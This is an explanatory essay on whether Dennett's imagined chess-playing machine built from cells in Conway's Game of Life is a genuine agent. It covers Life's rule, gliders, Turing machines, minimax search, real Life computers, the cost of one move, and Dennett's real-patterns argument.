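# Can a chess-playing machine built inside a cellular automaton be a genuine agent?

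## Cellular automata, chess programs and the question at issue

The Life chess machine is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *Real Patterns* (1991). It is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. With enough cells in the right starting arrangement, the grid works as a computer and can run a chess program. Dennett imagined such an arrangement playing chess against itself. A viewer who doesn't know this sees only flickering dots on the screen, but one who guesses that the dots make up a chess computer can ignore them and work out White's best move. From that move, the viewer can predict, with some risk of error, what a few trillion cells will do over a few hundred thousand generations.

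The automaton's rule does not refer to chess. Philosophers disagree about whether the grid really contains a player, a search for a good move, or even a computation. Some hold that these are only convenient ways of talking about cells.

### The rule of Life and the glider

Life is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each of which updates its state by one fixed rule from its own state and its neighbours' states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, four choices define almost any such system: the layout of the cells, the states a cell can have, which cells count as its neighbours, and the rule. The mathematician John Horton Conway introduced Life in 1970. Its cells are squares on a flat grid, and each is either on or off. A cell's neighbours are the eight squares that touch it at a side or a corner. The rule is this:

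- If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell is on in the next generation, whatever its state now.
- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell keeps its present state.
- With any other number of neighbours on, the cell is off in the next generation.

Martin Gardner, whose column *The Game of Life, Part I* (1970) brought Life to a wide public, described the same rule in terms of births, survivals and deaths. He stressed that all the changes happen at once, so a cell that has just turned on does not affect the other changes in that generation. Life involves no chance or hidden information, so anyone who knows which cells are on now can work out every later generation exactly.

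Most small patterns die out, stop changing or blink, but the glider travels. The diagram below shows five successive generations of the glider in the same four-by-four window, starting from the form in the pattern files of the textbook *Conway's Game of Life*. A hash marks a cell that is on.

```
 0        1        2        3        4

.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
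###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In the step from generation 0 to generation 1, the topmost cell goes off because it has only one neighbour on, and the left-hand cell of the row of three goes off for the same reason. The empty cell just above that left-hand cell comes on because it touches three cells that are on, and so does the empty cell below the middle of the row. The other three cells that were on have two or three neighbours on, so they stay on. Two cells also go off and two come on in each later step. By generation 2 the shape is a mirror image of the original, slightly shifted, and by generation 4 it is the original shape again, one cell lower and one cell further right.

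It is natural to say that one glider has moved one step southeast, even though cells have fixed places and no cell stayed on through all five frames. People talked that way from the start. LifeWiki's *Glider* recounts that Richard Guy, a mathematician in Conway's circle, noticed the first one in 1969 while the group was working through another pattern by hand, and called the others over to see a piece that was walking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Game of Life—And Looking for Generators* (2011), uses gliders to show what a level of explanation is, because a few words about a glider replace a cumbersome account of single cells. Gliders can also carry signals across the grid, which makes them useful for building a computer there.

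### Turing machines

The computer in Dennett's example is a Turing machine, an idealised device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. In the standard modern definition, the tape is endless. The machine scans one square at a time, and its state and the contents of that square determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state.

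Turing's first example is a machine with four states, completely described by a table of four lines. In the first state, the machine prints 0, moves right and enters the second. In the second, it only moves right and enters the third. In the third, it prints 1, moves right and enters the fourth. In the fourth, it only moves right and returns to the first. Started on a blank tape, it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, with a blank square after each digit.

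Because such a table is only a list of instructions, Turing could code it as a string of letters and put the string on the tape of another machine, the universal Turing machine. After the coded table, the universal machine keeps a record of what is on the other machine's tape, which square that machine is scanning, and what state it is in. It finds the instruction that fits this state and the scanned symbol, writes out the situation that results, and repeats the procedure. So one machine with one fixed table can do the work of any other, and what it does depends on the description at the start of its tape.

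Most computer scientists accept Turing's thesis that a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Such a machine can therefore play chess by following the program of any chess computer. Patterns of Life cells can form a universal machine, so Life can contain a chess player, or at least something that produces the same moves.

### How a chess program searches

The American mathematician Claude Shannon laid out the basic method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The program uses a formula to score positions. Shannon's example formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total, and adds small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. This score is misleading in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just captured a queen looks far ahead even if the opponent is about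 to take a queen back. So the program also generates the opponent's replies and scores the resulting positions before choosing a move.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose the program has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The numbers are scores from the program's side, so higher is better for the program and worse for the opponent.

```
           move A                 move B
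          /      \               /      \
      reply      reply       reply      reply
        3          5           2          9
```

The opponent will pick the reply with the lower score. After A that is the reply worth 3, so A is worth 3. After B it is the reply worth 2, so B is worth 2. The program compares 3 with 2 and plays A. In symbols:

max { min(3, 5), min(2, 9) } = max { 3, 2 } = 3

B contains the highest score in the tree, 9, and has the higher average, 5.5 against 4. The program still rejects B because an opponent who plays well will never allow the 9. This method is called minimax because it takes the maximum of a set of minimums. More generally, search means choosing a move by generating possible continuations, evaluating them and comparing the results.

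Real chess trees are much bigger. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities. Following every line from the opening position to the end of the game would mean examining about 10^120 variations. At a million variations a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years. A practical program therefore stops at some depth and relies on its scores for the positions it has reached.

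A lookup table could produce the same moves. Shannon described one, a "dictionary" that pairs every possible position with the right move, but dismissed it as unfeasible because chess has roughly 10^43 positions. For the small tree, the table would need one line: in this position, play A. A machine with that line plays exactly as the minimax program does, but it generates no replies and compares no numbers during play.

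Search does not depend on any particular hardware. Nicholas Carlini built the chess program in *A 2-ply minimax chess engine in 84,688 regular expressions* (2025) entirely from text-matching patterns that run one after another. It looks one move and one reply ahead, the same depth as the tree above. The essay *Angry Atoms*, a defence of reductionism, argues that a programmer who understands search trees can make a mechanical system compute plans, and that doing so is a real step across the gap between moving matter and thought.

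### Supervenience

Cells, gliders, machine states and chess moves belong to different levels of description, which are different vocabularies for describing one system. Philosophers often explain the relation between such levels by supervenience, which means that higher-level properties cannot differ unless lower-level ones do. If two chess computers of the same model have every transistor in the same state, and one is comparing A with B, then so is the other. The reverse does not hold, because a silicon computer and a Life machine could both be comparing A with B although they are physically quite different.

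Some properties of an object do not supervene on its microscopic make-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, but El Greco did not paint it, and it is worth much less at auction. Gliders are like the colours, since two grids that match cell for cell have the same gliders in the same places. Computation is harder to classify. If what a machine computes depends partly on how somebody reads its symbols, then computation is like the auction price, and two identical grids could compute different things.

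Even where supervenience holds, philosophers disagree about whether the higher-level properties are anything over and above the lower-level ones. Some argue that they are not, because they come automatically with the lower-level properties. Others reject that inference. Both sides can agree that the cells determine where every glider will go and still disagree about whether gliders are anything more than cells.

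### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Twenty years before the Life example, Dennett used a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971) to distinguish three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. With a chess computer, this would mean following the input through the circuits until a move comes out. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be a pointless and herculean labour. In practice, people take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, such as when the machine is not plugged in.

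Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do from how it is supposed to work. Someone with the chess program can go through its instructions by hand. The lower-scoring reply to move A scores 3 and the lower-scoring reply to move B scores 2, so the machine will play A. This prediction will be right if the machine does not break down.

Taking the intentional stance means ascribing beliefs and goals to the system and asking what it would be rational to do in its place. An opponent who has never seen the program can reason that the computer is trying to win, believes that B allows a reply worth only 2, and will therefore play A.

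All three give A as long as everything works. But if a programming error makes the program take the higher reply instead of the lower, it will value A at 5 and B at 9, and play B. Anyone who works through the faulty instructions will predict this, while the opponent who assumes a rational player will still expect A. If a wire has come loose, both predictions may be wrong, and only examining the hardware will show why.

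The same stances apply on the Life grid. The physical stance is perfectly reliable because it means applying the rule, but this takes an enormous amount of work for a machine of this size. Dennett pointed out that an observer can save most of that work by describing the machine in terms of symbols and machine states, and still more by describing it in terms of chess positions and the reasons for a move. These descriptions risk error, since the program may play badly, or stray debris may drift in and wreck the machine before the game is over.

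In 1971 Dennett drew only a limited conclusion from the success of the intentional stance. He held that one can predict a chess-playing computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that the predictions would be the same if one called these "information-store and goal-specifications" instead. He also called the rationality of a machine that only plays chess "pinched and artificial".

### What the question asks

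Whether the Life chess machine is a genuine agent depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the configuration computes at all. This is a question about implementation, the relation between a physical or cellular process and the abstract computation it carries out. The mathematics shows that one can match patterns of cells with the states and symbols of a Turing machine, but not whether such a match is enough for computing. The second is whether the search is a real feature of the system, with the machine actually comparing a 3 with a 2 before A appears, or exists only in an observer's description. The third is what agency requires. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and what more this requires is part of the dispute.

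These questions can have different answers. A grid that held a vast lookup table might well compute a move for each position, but it would not search for one. Someone could accept that the machine searches and still deny that it has the goal of winning in any sense that would make it an agent. Agency does not obviously require computation either. In Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another and heads for the cheese, and most people would call the mouse an agent without first asking whether its brain computes. The only firm link is that search requires computation, because generating, evaluating and comparing moves is itself a computation.

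Four positions dominate the debate. Dennett holds that the chess player is a real pattern, because describing the grid in terms of chess captures its behaviour far more briefly than listing its cells. On the second view, only the cells are real, and gliders, machine states and chess moves are shorthand for what the cells do. On the third, the grid computes only relative to an observer who interprets its patterns as symbols. On the fourth, the machine computes, and perhaps searches, but agency requires something more.

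## How a chess-playing machine can be built from cells

Dennett described the Life chess machine without designing one. In 1991, the case that it was possible rested on a proof. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Conway showed in *Winning Ways* (1982) that Life contains a universal computer. Paul Rendell completed the first full Turing machine on LifeWiki's list in 2000, and other enthusiasts have since built processors that run ordinary programs. We can use their designs to work out in some detail how to build a chess player from cells, and roughly how long it would take to make a move.

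### Signals and logic gates

The signals in Rendell's machine are mostly streams of gliders. They come from guns, patterns that send out a glider at regular intervals. Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, mainly uses the Gosper gun, which produces one every 30 generations. Its stream has time slots 30 generations apart, and a glider in a slot stands for 1 while an empty slot stands for 0.

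When two glider streams cross at right angles with the right timing, gliders that meet destroy each other, which is enough to build logic gates. To invert a signal A, the builder fires an unbroken stream from a gun across it. Each glider in A removes one glider from the gun's stream, and each gap in A lets one through, so the gun's stream emerges as the inverse of A.

Now let a second signal, B, cross this inverted stream. A glider in B survives only if it meets a gap, and the gaps are where A had a glider. What remains of B is a signal with a 1 only where A and B both had a 1:

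```
slot                          1   2   3   4
signal A                      1   0   1   0
gun's stream after meeting A  0   1   0   1    NOT A
signal B                      1   1   0   0
B after meeting NOT A         1   0   0   0    A AND B
```

A builder can use NOT and AND gates to make a circuit for any table of zeros and ones, but needs other parts to keep the signals in order. In slot 4 above, a glider from the inverted stream meets nothing and flies on. An eater, a small stationary pattern that absorbs a glider and then recovers its shape, can remove it. A collision uses up the gliders involved, so a signal needed in two places must first pass through a duplicator. Reflectors turn gliders round corners.

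According to Hackaday's *A Computer In The Game Of Life* (2020), Nicolas Loizeau built a computer from one type each of gun, eater, reflector and duplicator. The distances between gates have to be exact, because a glider that arrives a few generations early or late will miss the glider it should hit or leave debris. The machine was also much too large to lay out by hand, so Loizeau wrote Python code to place the parts.

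### Memory

Gliders are always moving, so Rendell stores data by keeping them in a loop. The key part is a duplicator that he discovered and named the fanout. It has eight variants, which differ by one generation in the timing of one output relative to the other, so a designer can choose the one that makes a loop close at the right moment.

In a memory cell, one output of the fanout feeds back into its input, so the same pattern of gliders circulates until something disturbs it. The pattern takes 240 generations to go round the smallest loop. With one slot every 30 generations, the loop has room for eight gliders, so it stores eight bits.

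The fanout's other output is a continuous copy of the stored pattern, which is normally blocked by a stream of gliders from another gun. A control signal reads the cell by removing eight consecutive gliders from the blocking stream. The copy passes through the gap while the original keeps circulating, so reading the cell does not erase it.

### The Turing machine

Rendell's machine from 2000 has three states and three symbols, so its table of instructions is a square of nine memory cells, with a row for each state and a column for each symbol. Each memory cell holds eight bits, of which four give the next state, three give the symbol to write and one gives the direction of movement.

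The machine looks up an instruction as follows:

1. The current state travels past the rows as a coded signal, and the scanned symbol travels past the columns. Each row and column has its own number in a memory cell, and a comparator checks the signal against it.
2. The matching row and the matching column each send out a spaceship, a moving pattern that is larger than a glider and twice as fast. The two spaceships collide beside the selected cell. Another pattern turns the debris into a glider, which opens the cell.
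3. Eight more spaceships fly past the open cell. Each glider that comes out destroys one of them, so the gaps in the fleet carry the contents of the cell away.
4. Further circuits separate the parts of the instruction. The next state goes through a delay loop and back to the table for the next cycle, while the symbol and the direction go to the tape.

The comparator in the first step is a head-on collision between two signals, with a third stream of gliders passing between them. If both signals have a glider in the same slot, the two gliders destroy each other and the third stream gets through unharmed, as it does if neither signal has one. But a glider that arrives alone knocks a glider out of the third stream, so any gap in that stream means the numbers differ.

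For the tape, Rendell uses two stacks, which are stores that return the most recently added item first. One stack holds everything to the left of the scanned square and the other holds everything to the right. Suppose the machine scans a 1, writes 0 in its place and moves right. The new 0 goes onto the left stack, and the top symbol of the right stack becomes the scanned symbol:

```
           left stack     scanned     right stack
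before       1 0 1           1          0 1 1
after      1 0 1 0           0          1 1
```

The effect is the same as moving along a tape, except that the tape moves and the machine stays still. Each place in a stack is a trap whose walls are two streams of gliders. A glider that hits a wall in the right way bounces straight back, so it shuttles between the walls until control signals open gaps to let it out. A trap holds up to three gliders, each present or absent, which gives eight possible symbols, although the first machine uses only three.

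The whole pattern has 36,500 live cells in an area of 1,700 by 1,600 cells. One cycle, in which the machine reads a symbol, writes one and moves, takes 11,040 generations. Rendell's test program doubles the length of a string of symbols, turning 11 into 1111 in 15 cycles, or 165,600 generations.

### The universal machine

By 2010 Rendell had enlarged the design into a universal Turing machine. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* reports that it has 13 states and eight symbols. To simulate one step of another machine, it moves from its record of that machine's tape to the coded description of that machine and back.

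The universal machine covers 12,690 by 12,652 cells and takes 18,960 generations per cycle, according to Rendell's thesis. A small multiplying machine works out 4 × 4 in 443 steps, but the universal machine needed 57,108 cycles to imitate them, or just over a billion generations. Rendell's laptop ran these in 21 minutes with Hashlife, an algorithm that saves time by reusing results when the same arrangement of cells recurs.

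The 2010 machine had a tape of fixed length, so it could run out of room. Rendell later added convoys of moving patterns whose gliders collide to build new stack cells faster than the machine can use them. A true universal machine needs a tape that can keep growing because some computations have no limit on the space they use. A chess program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead can run on a long enough finite tape.

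One could write a chess program for Rendell's machine, but it would be very slow. The machine takes a billion generations to multiply 4 by 4, and the program would have to do a great deal of arithmetic for every chess position. A processor with numbered memory locations and built-in instructions such as addition is much more practical.

### Tetris, Lisp and the missing chess program

The best-known processor of this kind was built to run the video game Tetris. Slashdot's *'Tetris' Recreated In Conway's 'Game of Life'* recounts that someone challenged the users of a Stack Exchange site in 2013 to make a Life pattern on which one could play the game, and that seven contributors posted an answer four years later, after a year and a half of work. Hackaday's *Building a Working Game of Tetris in Conway's Game of Life* (2017) describes how they built a general processor, with an assembler and compiler,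 and then wrote Tetris as a program for it. The game has all seven shapes, which move, rotate and drop.

*Lisp in Conway's Game of Life* adapts that processor to run programs in Lisp, a programming language from 1958. It has five layers:

- The user writes a Lisp program and stores its text in the machine's memory by editing certain cells.
- An interpreter, written in the language C, carries out the Lisp program.
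- A compiler translates the interpreter into assembly language, the basic instructions of the processor.
- The processor itself is a pattern in VarLife, a cellular automaton with eight states in which circuits are easier to build than in Life.
- In the final pattern, a block of 2,048 by 2,048 Life cells replaces each VarLife cell. Over 35,328 generations of Life, the blocks do what the VarLife cells would do in one.

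One of the sample programs multiplies 3 by 14 and prints the result. It takes 4,425 processor cycles and 3,724,032,866,304 generations of Life, or about 8.4 × 10^8 generations per cycle. The answer, 42, appears at the bottom of the memory as two binary numbers, 110100 and 110010, which are the standard codes for the characters "4" and "2". The run took a little over six hours on a home computer.

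Nobody seems to have published a chess program that runs in Life, or even one for noughts and crosses. LifeWiki's survey of Life computers, which runs to December 2024 and includes a 32-bit processor with 15 registers, mentions neither. The Tetris program applies the rules of the game, but a person chooses the moves. Under the terms of the challenge, which Durusau quotes in *Build a working game of Tetris in Conway's Game of Life*, the player moves a piece by changing cells by hand at a specific generation.

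A chess player in Life needs a computer and chess software, and Nicholas Carlini has built each in a separate project. *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life* describes a processor he made from Life logic gates, on which he ran a program that finds the factors of 15. In the other project, he first built a general computer from text-matching patterns and then wrote chess software for it. The same approach is possible in Life. The Lisp project can already compile C code for its processor, and C is a common language for chess programs. An existing program would still need drastic trimming to fit the machine's small memory.

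### Storing positions and moves

A chess position takes up little memory. Each square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, six for each side. Four bits are enough to distinguish these 13 possibilities, so the board needs 64 × 4 = 256 bits. The Lisp machine's memory consists of 16-bit words, so the board fits in 16 of them. One more word can record whose turn it is and details such as whether castling is still allowed.

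A move fits in a single word. With the squares numbered from 0 to 63, starting at a1 and going along each row in turn, six bits give the square that a piece leaves and six give the square where it lands. The remaining four bits can say what a pawn becomes when it reaches the far side. A pawn move from e2 to e4, for instance, goes from square 12 to square 28:

```
0000   001100   011100
        12       28
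```

A simple search stores only the line of play it is examining and the best values found so far. A line three moves deep would need four positions, or 68 words of memory. One of the Lisp project's sample programs used 943 words, so there is enough room for a shallow search.

### What one move would cost

Time is a bigger problem. Suppose that the program examines 10,000 positions before it moves. At Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves per position, lines of only three moves, counting both sides, already lead to 27,000 positions, so this is a modest search. Suppose also that it takes 1,000 processor cycles to generate and score a position, which allows about 15 cycles for each square of the board. Then, at the Lisp machine's speed, a single move costs:

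10,000 positions × 1,000 cycles × 8.4 × 10^8 generations = 8.4 × 10^15 generations

The 1,000 cycles are an assumption, and a careful program could well need several times as many. The cost would rise in proportion.

On the computer that printed 42, one processor cycle took about five seconds, so the chess move would take about 600 days. When the same processor ran directly in VarLife, without the blocks of Life cells, the multiplication finished in just over a minute, and the chess move would take less than two days.

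If Dennett's "few hundred thousand" generations means 300,000, the estimate above is about 28 billion times higher. Much of the difference comes from the blocks, which a better design might avoid. But even if circuits in Life could do in one generation what the VarLife processor does in one of its own, the search would take about 2.4 × 10^11 generations, or 800,000 times Dennett's figure. In 300,000 generations, Rendell's first Turing machine completes only 27 cycles.

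The guess doesn't fit well with Dennett's figure of 10^13 cells for the size of the grid either. That figure was the writer William Poundstone's estimate for a self-reproducing machine, which has to build copies of itself as well as compute. A square of 10^13 cells is more than three million cells across. Nothing in Life can travel faster than one cell per generation, so in 300,000 generations a signal could cover less than a tenth of the width.

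A size of 10^13 cells is reasonable for a chess computer, though by coincidence. The Lisp machine has about 4.9 million non-blank VarLife cells, and the blocks that replace them cover about 2 × 10^13 Life cells. Rendell's universal machine uses only 160 million, so a slower chess player could be far smaller.

The thought experiment still works, because the more generations a move takes, the more work an observer saves by thinking about chess instead of cells. Computing a single move by updating 2 × 10^13 cells one at a time for 8.4 × 10^15 generations would take more than 10^29 applications of the rule.

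### One comparison, from chess down to cells

In the small tree described earlier, the program finds that move A is worth 3 and move B is worth 2, so it chooses A. Suppose a program running on the Lisp machine's processor has stored A as the best move so far and has just worked out the value of B.

In the C code, the comparison is a single line that replaces the best move with B if B has the higher value. The compiler turns this line into a few processor instructions. A common method is to subtract one value from the other and check whether the result is negative. In the usual binary code for negative numbers, a word that starts with 1 is negative:

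```
value of B     0000000000000010      2
value of A     0000000000000011      3
B minus A      1111111111111111     -1
```

The subtraction starts at the right. In the last column, 0 minus 1 gives 1, with a 1 borrowed from the next column. In that column, 1 minus 1 minus the borrowed 1 again gives 1 and another borrow. Every remaining column has 0 minus 0 minus the borrowed 1, so the borrowing continues to the left-hand end and puts a 1 there. The processor tests that leftmost bit. Because it is 1, A stays in the word reserved for the best move. If it had been 0, B would have replaced A, except in a tie.

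One level down, the bits are signals in VarLife circuits, and the gates that carry out the subtraction are arrangements of VarLife cells. Below that, each VarLife cell is a block of about four million Life cells. The block has an on form and an off form, and signals made of gliders and spaceships inside it determine which form it takes next, based on the forms of the neighbouring blocks. At the bottom, each Life cell follows the rule of Life.

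The 3 and the 2 are each stored across many Life cells. The number 3 is a word of memory with sixteen places for bits. Two are in the condition that stands for 1, and the other fourteen are in the condition that stands for 0. The designer chooses which condition stands for which, and can choose differently in different parts of a machine. In Rendell's memory cells a glider means 1, but in the fleet of spaceships that collects the data, a missing spaceship means 1. The machine works because each circuit is built for the signals that reach it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a code belongs to the grid itself or only to somebody's way of reading it.

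The machine also has to output the move it chooses. If A is the pawn move from e2 to e4, the word for the best move will contain 0000001100011100. To read it, an observer must know where the word is and which code it uses. The observer must also wait until the search has finished, because the word can change before then. If the program had examined B first, the word would have held B before switching to A. The program could also print the move as text, as the Lisp machine prints 42. The Lisp project supplies scripts that convert the cells of the output area into ordinary characters.

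Dennett's machine plays against itself, so it has to use the move as well as display it. When the search ends, the program reads the numbers of the two squares from the word, empties e2 in the stored board and puts the pawn on e4. It then searches for Black's reply from the new position. If the word had been different, the program would have changed the board differently and searched a different tree, even with nobody watching the screen.

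## Dennett's case that the chess player is a real pattern

Sixteen years before *Real Patterns*, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote a short memo, *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), in which he imagined several computers built from Life cells on the same grid. Each one stores the rule and the grid's starting arrangement, which is all the information it needs to work out any later state. Each is also programmed with goals that require it to communicate, cooperate and compete with the others. McCarthy thought it evident that such a computer would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others, even though it knew the physics of its world completely.

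A computer made of cells simulates the grid more slowly than the grid itself runs, so its forecasts come too late. McCarthy repeated the example at greater length in 1979, now calling the computers Life robots, and argued that no ingenious method would solve this problem. If some method could forecast any Life configuration ahead of time, a builder could make a robot that uses it to forecast its own next action and then does the opposite, making the forecast false. No method can therefore forecast every configuration, although some, such as a lone glider, are easy to forecast.

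McCarthy admitted he could not prove that the robots need the idea of belief. The argument about speed shows only that they need some kind of shortcut. Dennett's argument is about what it means when such a shortcut works.

### The argument in outline

Dennett's main subject in 1991 was human belief. He wanted a position between the view that beliefs are things in the head, as real as viruses, and the view that there are none. He had compared them to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points but which physicists can't easily do without. Critics attacked the comparison from both sides. One thought it obvious that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another thought it obvious that they are real. So Dennett turned to patterns, where he believed he could show that the middle position was right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

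1. There is a pattern in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item.
2. Such a description may exist whether or not anybody has found it.
3. A description that gets some details wrong may still have caught a real pattern, and steady success in prediction is the evidence that it has.
4. Describing the Life chess machine as a chess player predicts what the cells will do, with few errors and an enormous saving of work.
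5. The chess player is therefore a real pattern in the cells, and people's beliefs and desires are real patterns in their behaviour in the same sense.

### Nine hundred dots

To explain the first step, Dennett printed six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. It printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which gives five black squares, a pattern Dennett called bar code. It also added random noise, in amounts that varied between frames. The squares are almost perfect in frame D, but the noise has erased them in frame F.

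Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett called this list the bit map, and it works for any frame. Frame D can be described more briefly by stating the bar rule and listing the few dots that break it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. Dennett used this definition to say that a series has a pattern if something shorter will reproduce it.

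We can work out how much noise a pattern can survive. It takes ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so listing the exceptions one by one stops paying once about ninety dots are wrong. A better method is to number all the possible sets of exceptions of a given size and send only the number of the right set:

```
dots that break     listed        sent as the
the bar rule        one by one    number of a set
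  9   (1%)             90 bits        70 bits
 90  (10%)            900            418
225  (25%)          2,250            725
450  (50%)          4,500            895
```

Stating the bar rule and the number of exceptions takes perhaps a few dozen more bits. By Dennett's test, the bars are therefore still present in a frame with a quarter of its dots wrong, the noise level he gives for frames A and C, but not in a frame with half its dots wrong.

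Dennett argues that sending just the letter "D" would be cheating, because a fair code has to cover every possible frame. There are 2^900 frames, so the names would themselves be 900 bits long.

The test does not depend on what anyone can see. The bars are easy to see when the bits are printed in rows of ninety, but the same bits printed as a string of base-16 digits would look like nonsense to almost everyone. Knowledge also affects which patterns people can see. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance and recall it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces stand on random squares. Dennett concluded that the patterns are there all along, though observers differ in which ones they can find.

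### Brevity against error

An exact copy is often unnecessary. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bar rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his calculations are laborious. Brown says his pattern is the real one and Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his method is quick and he can place more bets.

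Dennett thought both patterns were real, since both allow better predictions than chance. Which one to use depends on how serious mistakes would be and how much calculation a person can do. Scientists make the same tradeoff between accuracy and ease of calculation when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

The faulty chess program described earlier is an example. Suppose Jones treats it as an ordinary player who often blunders, while Brown has noticed that it always expects its opponent to help. Brown wins the bet on moves A and B. His description is only slightly longer than Jones's, and in this case the better prediction easily justifies the extra length.

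### From cells to chess moves

Dennett called the step from fixed cells to travelling gliders a change of ontology, meaning a change in what one takes to exist. Its drawback is that statements about gliders need a proviso such as "if nothing gets in the way", while the rule of Life has no exceptions.

An observer who thinks in gliders can calculate how far one travels diagonally in 4,000 generations by dividing 4,000 by four, which gives 1,000 cells. To get the same answer, an observer who thinks in cells has to apply the rule 100,000 times, even when updating only the five-by-five window around the glider.

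Higher up, the savings are much larger. For the chess computer estimated in the previous section, predicting one move would take roughly the following:

| What the observer follows | Work for one move |
|---|---|
| Cells | more than 10^29 applications of the rule |
| Machine instructions | 10^7 processor cycles |
| Chess positions in the search | 10^4 positions to generate and score |
| A player trying to win | one judgement about the best move |

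The last line requires some skill at chess and gives the least certain answer. Dennett says in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. By Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves, that leaves about three. Even a one-in-three guess is remarkable, though, because it is also a prediction about trillions of cells.

To translate the move back into cells, the observer needs an interpretation scheme that pairs arrangements of cells with chess symbols. Someone who expects rook takes queen can then predict that a particular stream of gliders will appear. Because this prediction is about the grid, a sceptic who knows no chess can check it by looking.

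Dennett's machine plays against itself, which makes it a cleaner example than a machine playing a person, whose moves would bring outside purposes into the data. But self-play also makes it a little odd to ascribe goals to the machine. The observer has to suppose that the configuration wants White to win on one turn and Black to win on the next, although one program chooses both moves. Dennett wrote simply of a chess player trying to achieve checkmate.

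The chess machine differs from the frames of dots, where a pattern saves length. A full record of a Life game is already hugely compressible without any mention of chess, because one can send the first generation and the rule and let the receiver work out the rest. Knowing the design shortens the record further, since a script that places guns and eaters is much shorter than a list of cells. The chess description keeps the moves but drops nearly everything about the cells, so it saves work in prediction but can't reproduce the record. The case for the chess player therefore rests mainly on the third step of the argument, about predicting reliably with little work, and much less on the first.

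### Fodor, Davidson, Rorty and Churchland

Dennett called his view mild realism and set it among four others.

Jerry Fodor held the strongest kind of realism about beliefs. He thought beliefs are real only if they are also structures in the brain, sentences in an inner language of thought. On his view, the pattern we notice in people's behaviour is a clean inner pattern with noise added, just as the frames came from a clean rule with noise added.

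Dennett replied with frames made the opposite way. He scattered black dots around five centres, densely in the middle and more thinly further out, with no edges. A program then repeatedly picked a random slit three dots high and made all three dots match the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although no instruction described a bar, and "bar code" is still a good description of the result. Beliefs might get their sharp edges in a similar way, because people have to put their attitudes into separate words.

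The Life chess machine partly meets Fodor's requirement, since it has a stored word for the best move. Other things an observer might ascribe to it, such as a fondness for bringing the queen out early, may have no stored word.

Richard Rorty, at the other end, thought the pattern existed only for the observer. Dennett asked why, then, ascribing beliefs works better than astrology. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a chart of Maine than with a road map of Kansas because the chart is accurate. Astrologers also see patterns, but people have become rich only by selling them, not by betting on them. Rorty could say that people who believe in beliefs merely encourage one another. That reply is hard to apply to Life, where anyone can check whether the predicted gliders appear.

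Paul Churchland agreed that we can predict behavior well by attributing beliefs, but expected neuroscience to replace this method with something better. Dennett thought this possible and was willing to discuss how likely it was. Adding detail to a description always removes more errors eventually, but the most detailed description is the bit map, which is too laborious for almost anyone to use. Life already has a perfect lower-level science, but anyone who relied on it to play against the machine would never finish a game.

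Donald Davidson's position was the closest to Dennett's. Both thought that describing someone's beliefs indirectly measures something complicated in how that person is disposed to behave, but they disagreed about how to interpret rival measurements.

### Two conflicting patterns

The disagreement goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that two translation manuals could fit everything a speaker says and does and still differ, with no further fact to decide between them. Davidson saw little threat in this because he thought the two manuals were like two temperature scales, on which 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius describe the same temperature.

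Dennett thought that rival interpretations could disagree about what will happen. He imagined that Jones and Brown each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Suppose each answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions about her. They agree on 90 and are right about 80 of these. They disagree on the other ten and each is right about five, so both end up with 85 correct. If there is no pattern in which of them is right when they disagree, neither can improve his account by borrowing from the other, and each will attribute his own misses to noise.

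Dennett denied that either Brown or Jones must be closer to what Ella really believes. In his hardest case, Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett granted that a close look at her brain in the last moments before she acts would surely favour Brown, but pointed out that looking this closely means leaving the intentional stance for a lower one. Both interpreters had agreed to ignore such details to get a usable description. Brown will fail in other cases because he ignored warning signs in the same way.

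The two patterns are equally real because both pass Dennett's only test. Each lets us predict far better than chance with a manageable amount of work, and more than one description can pass. Dennett still rejected some interpretations, such as those that can be kept only by inventing stranger and stranger beliefs.

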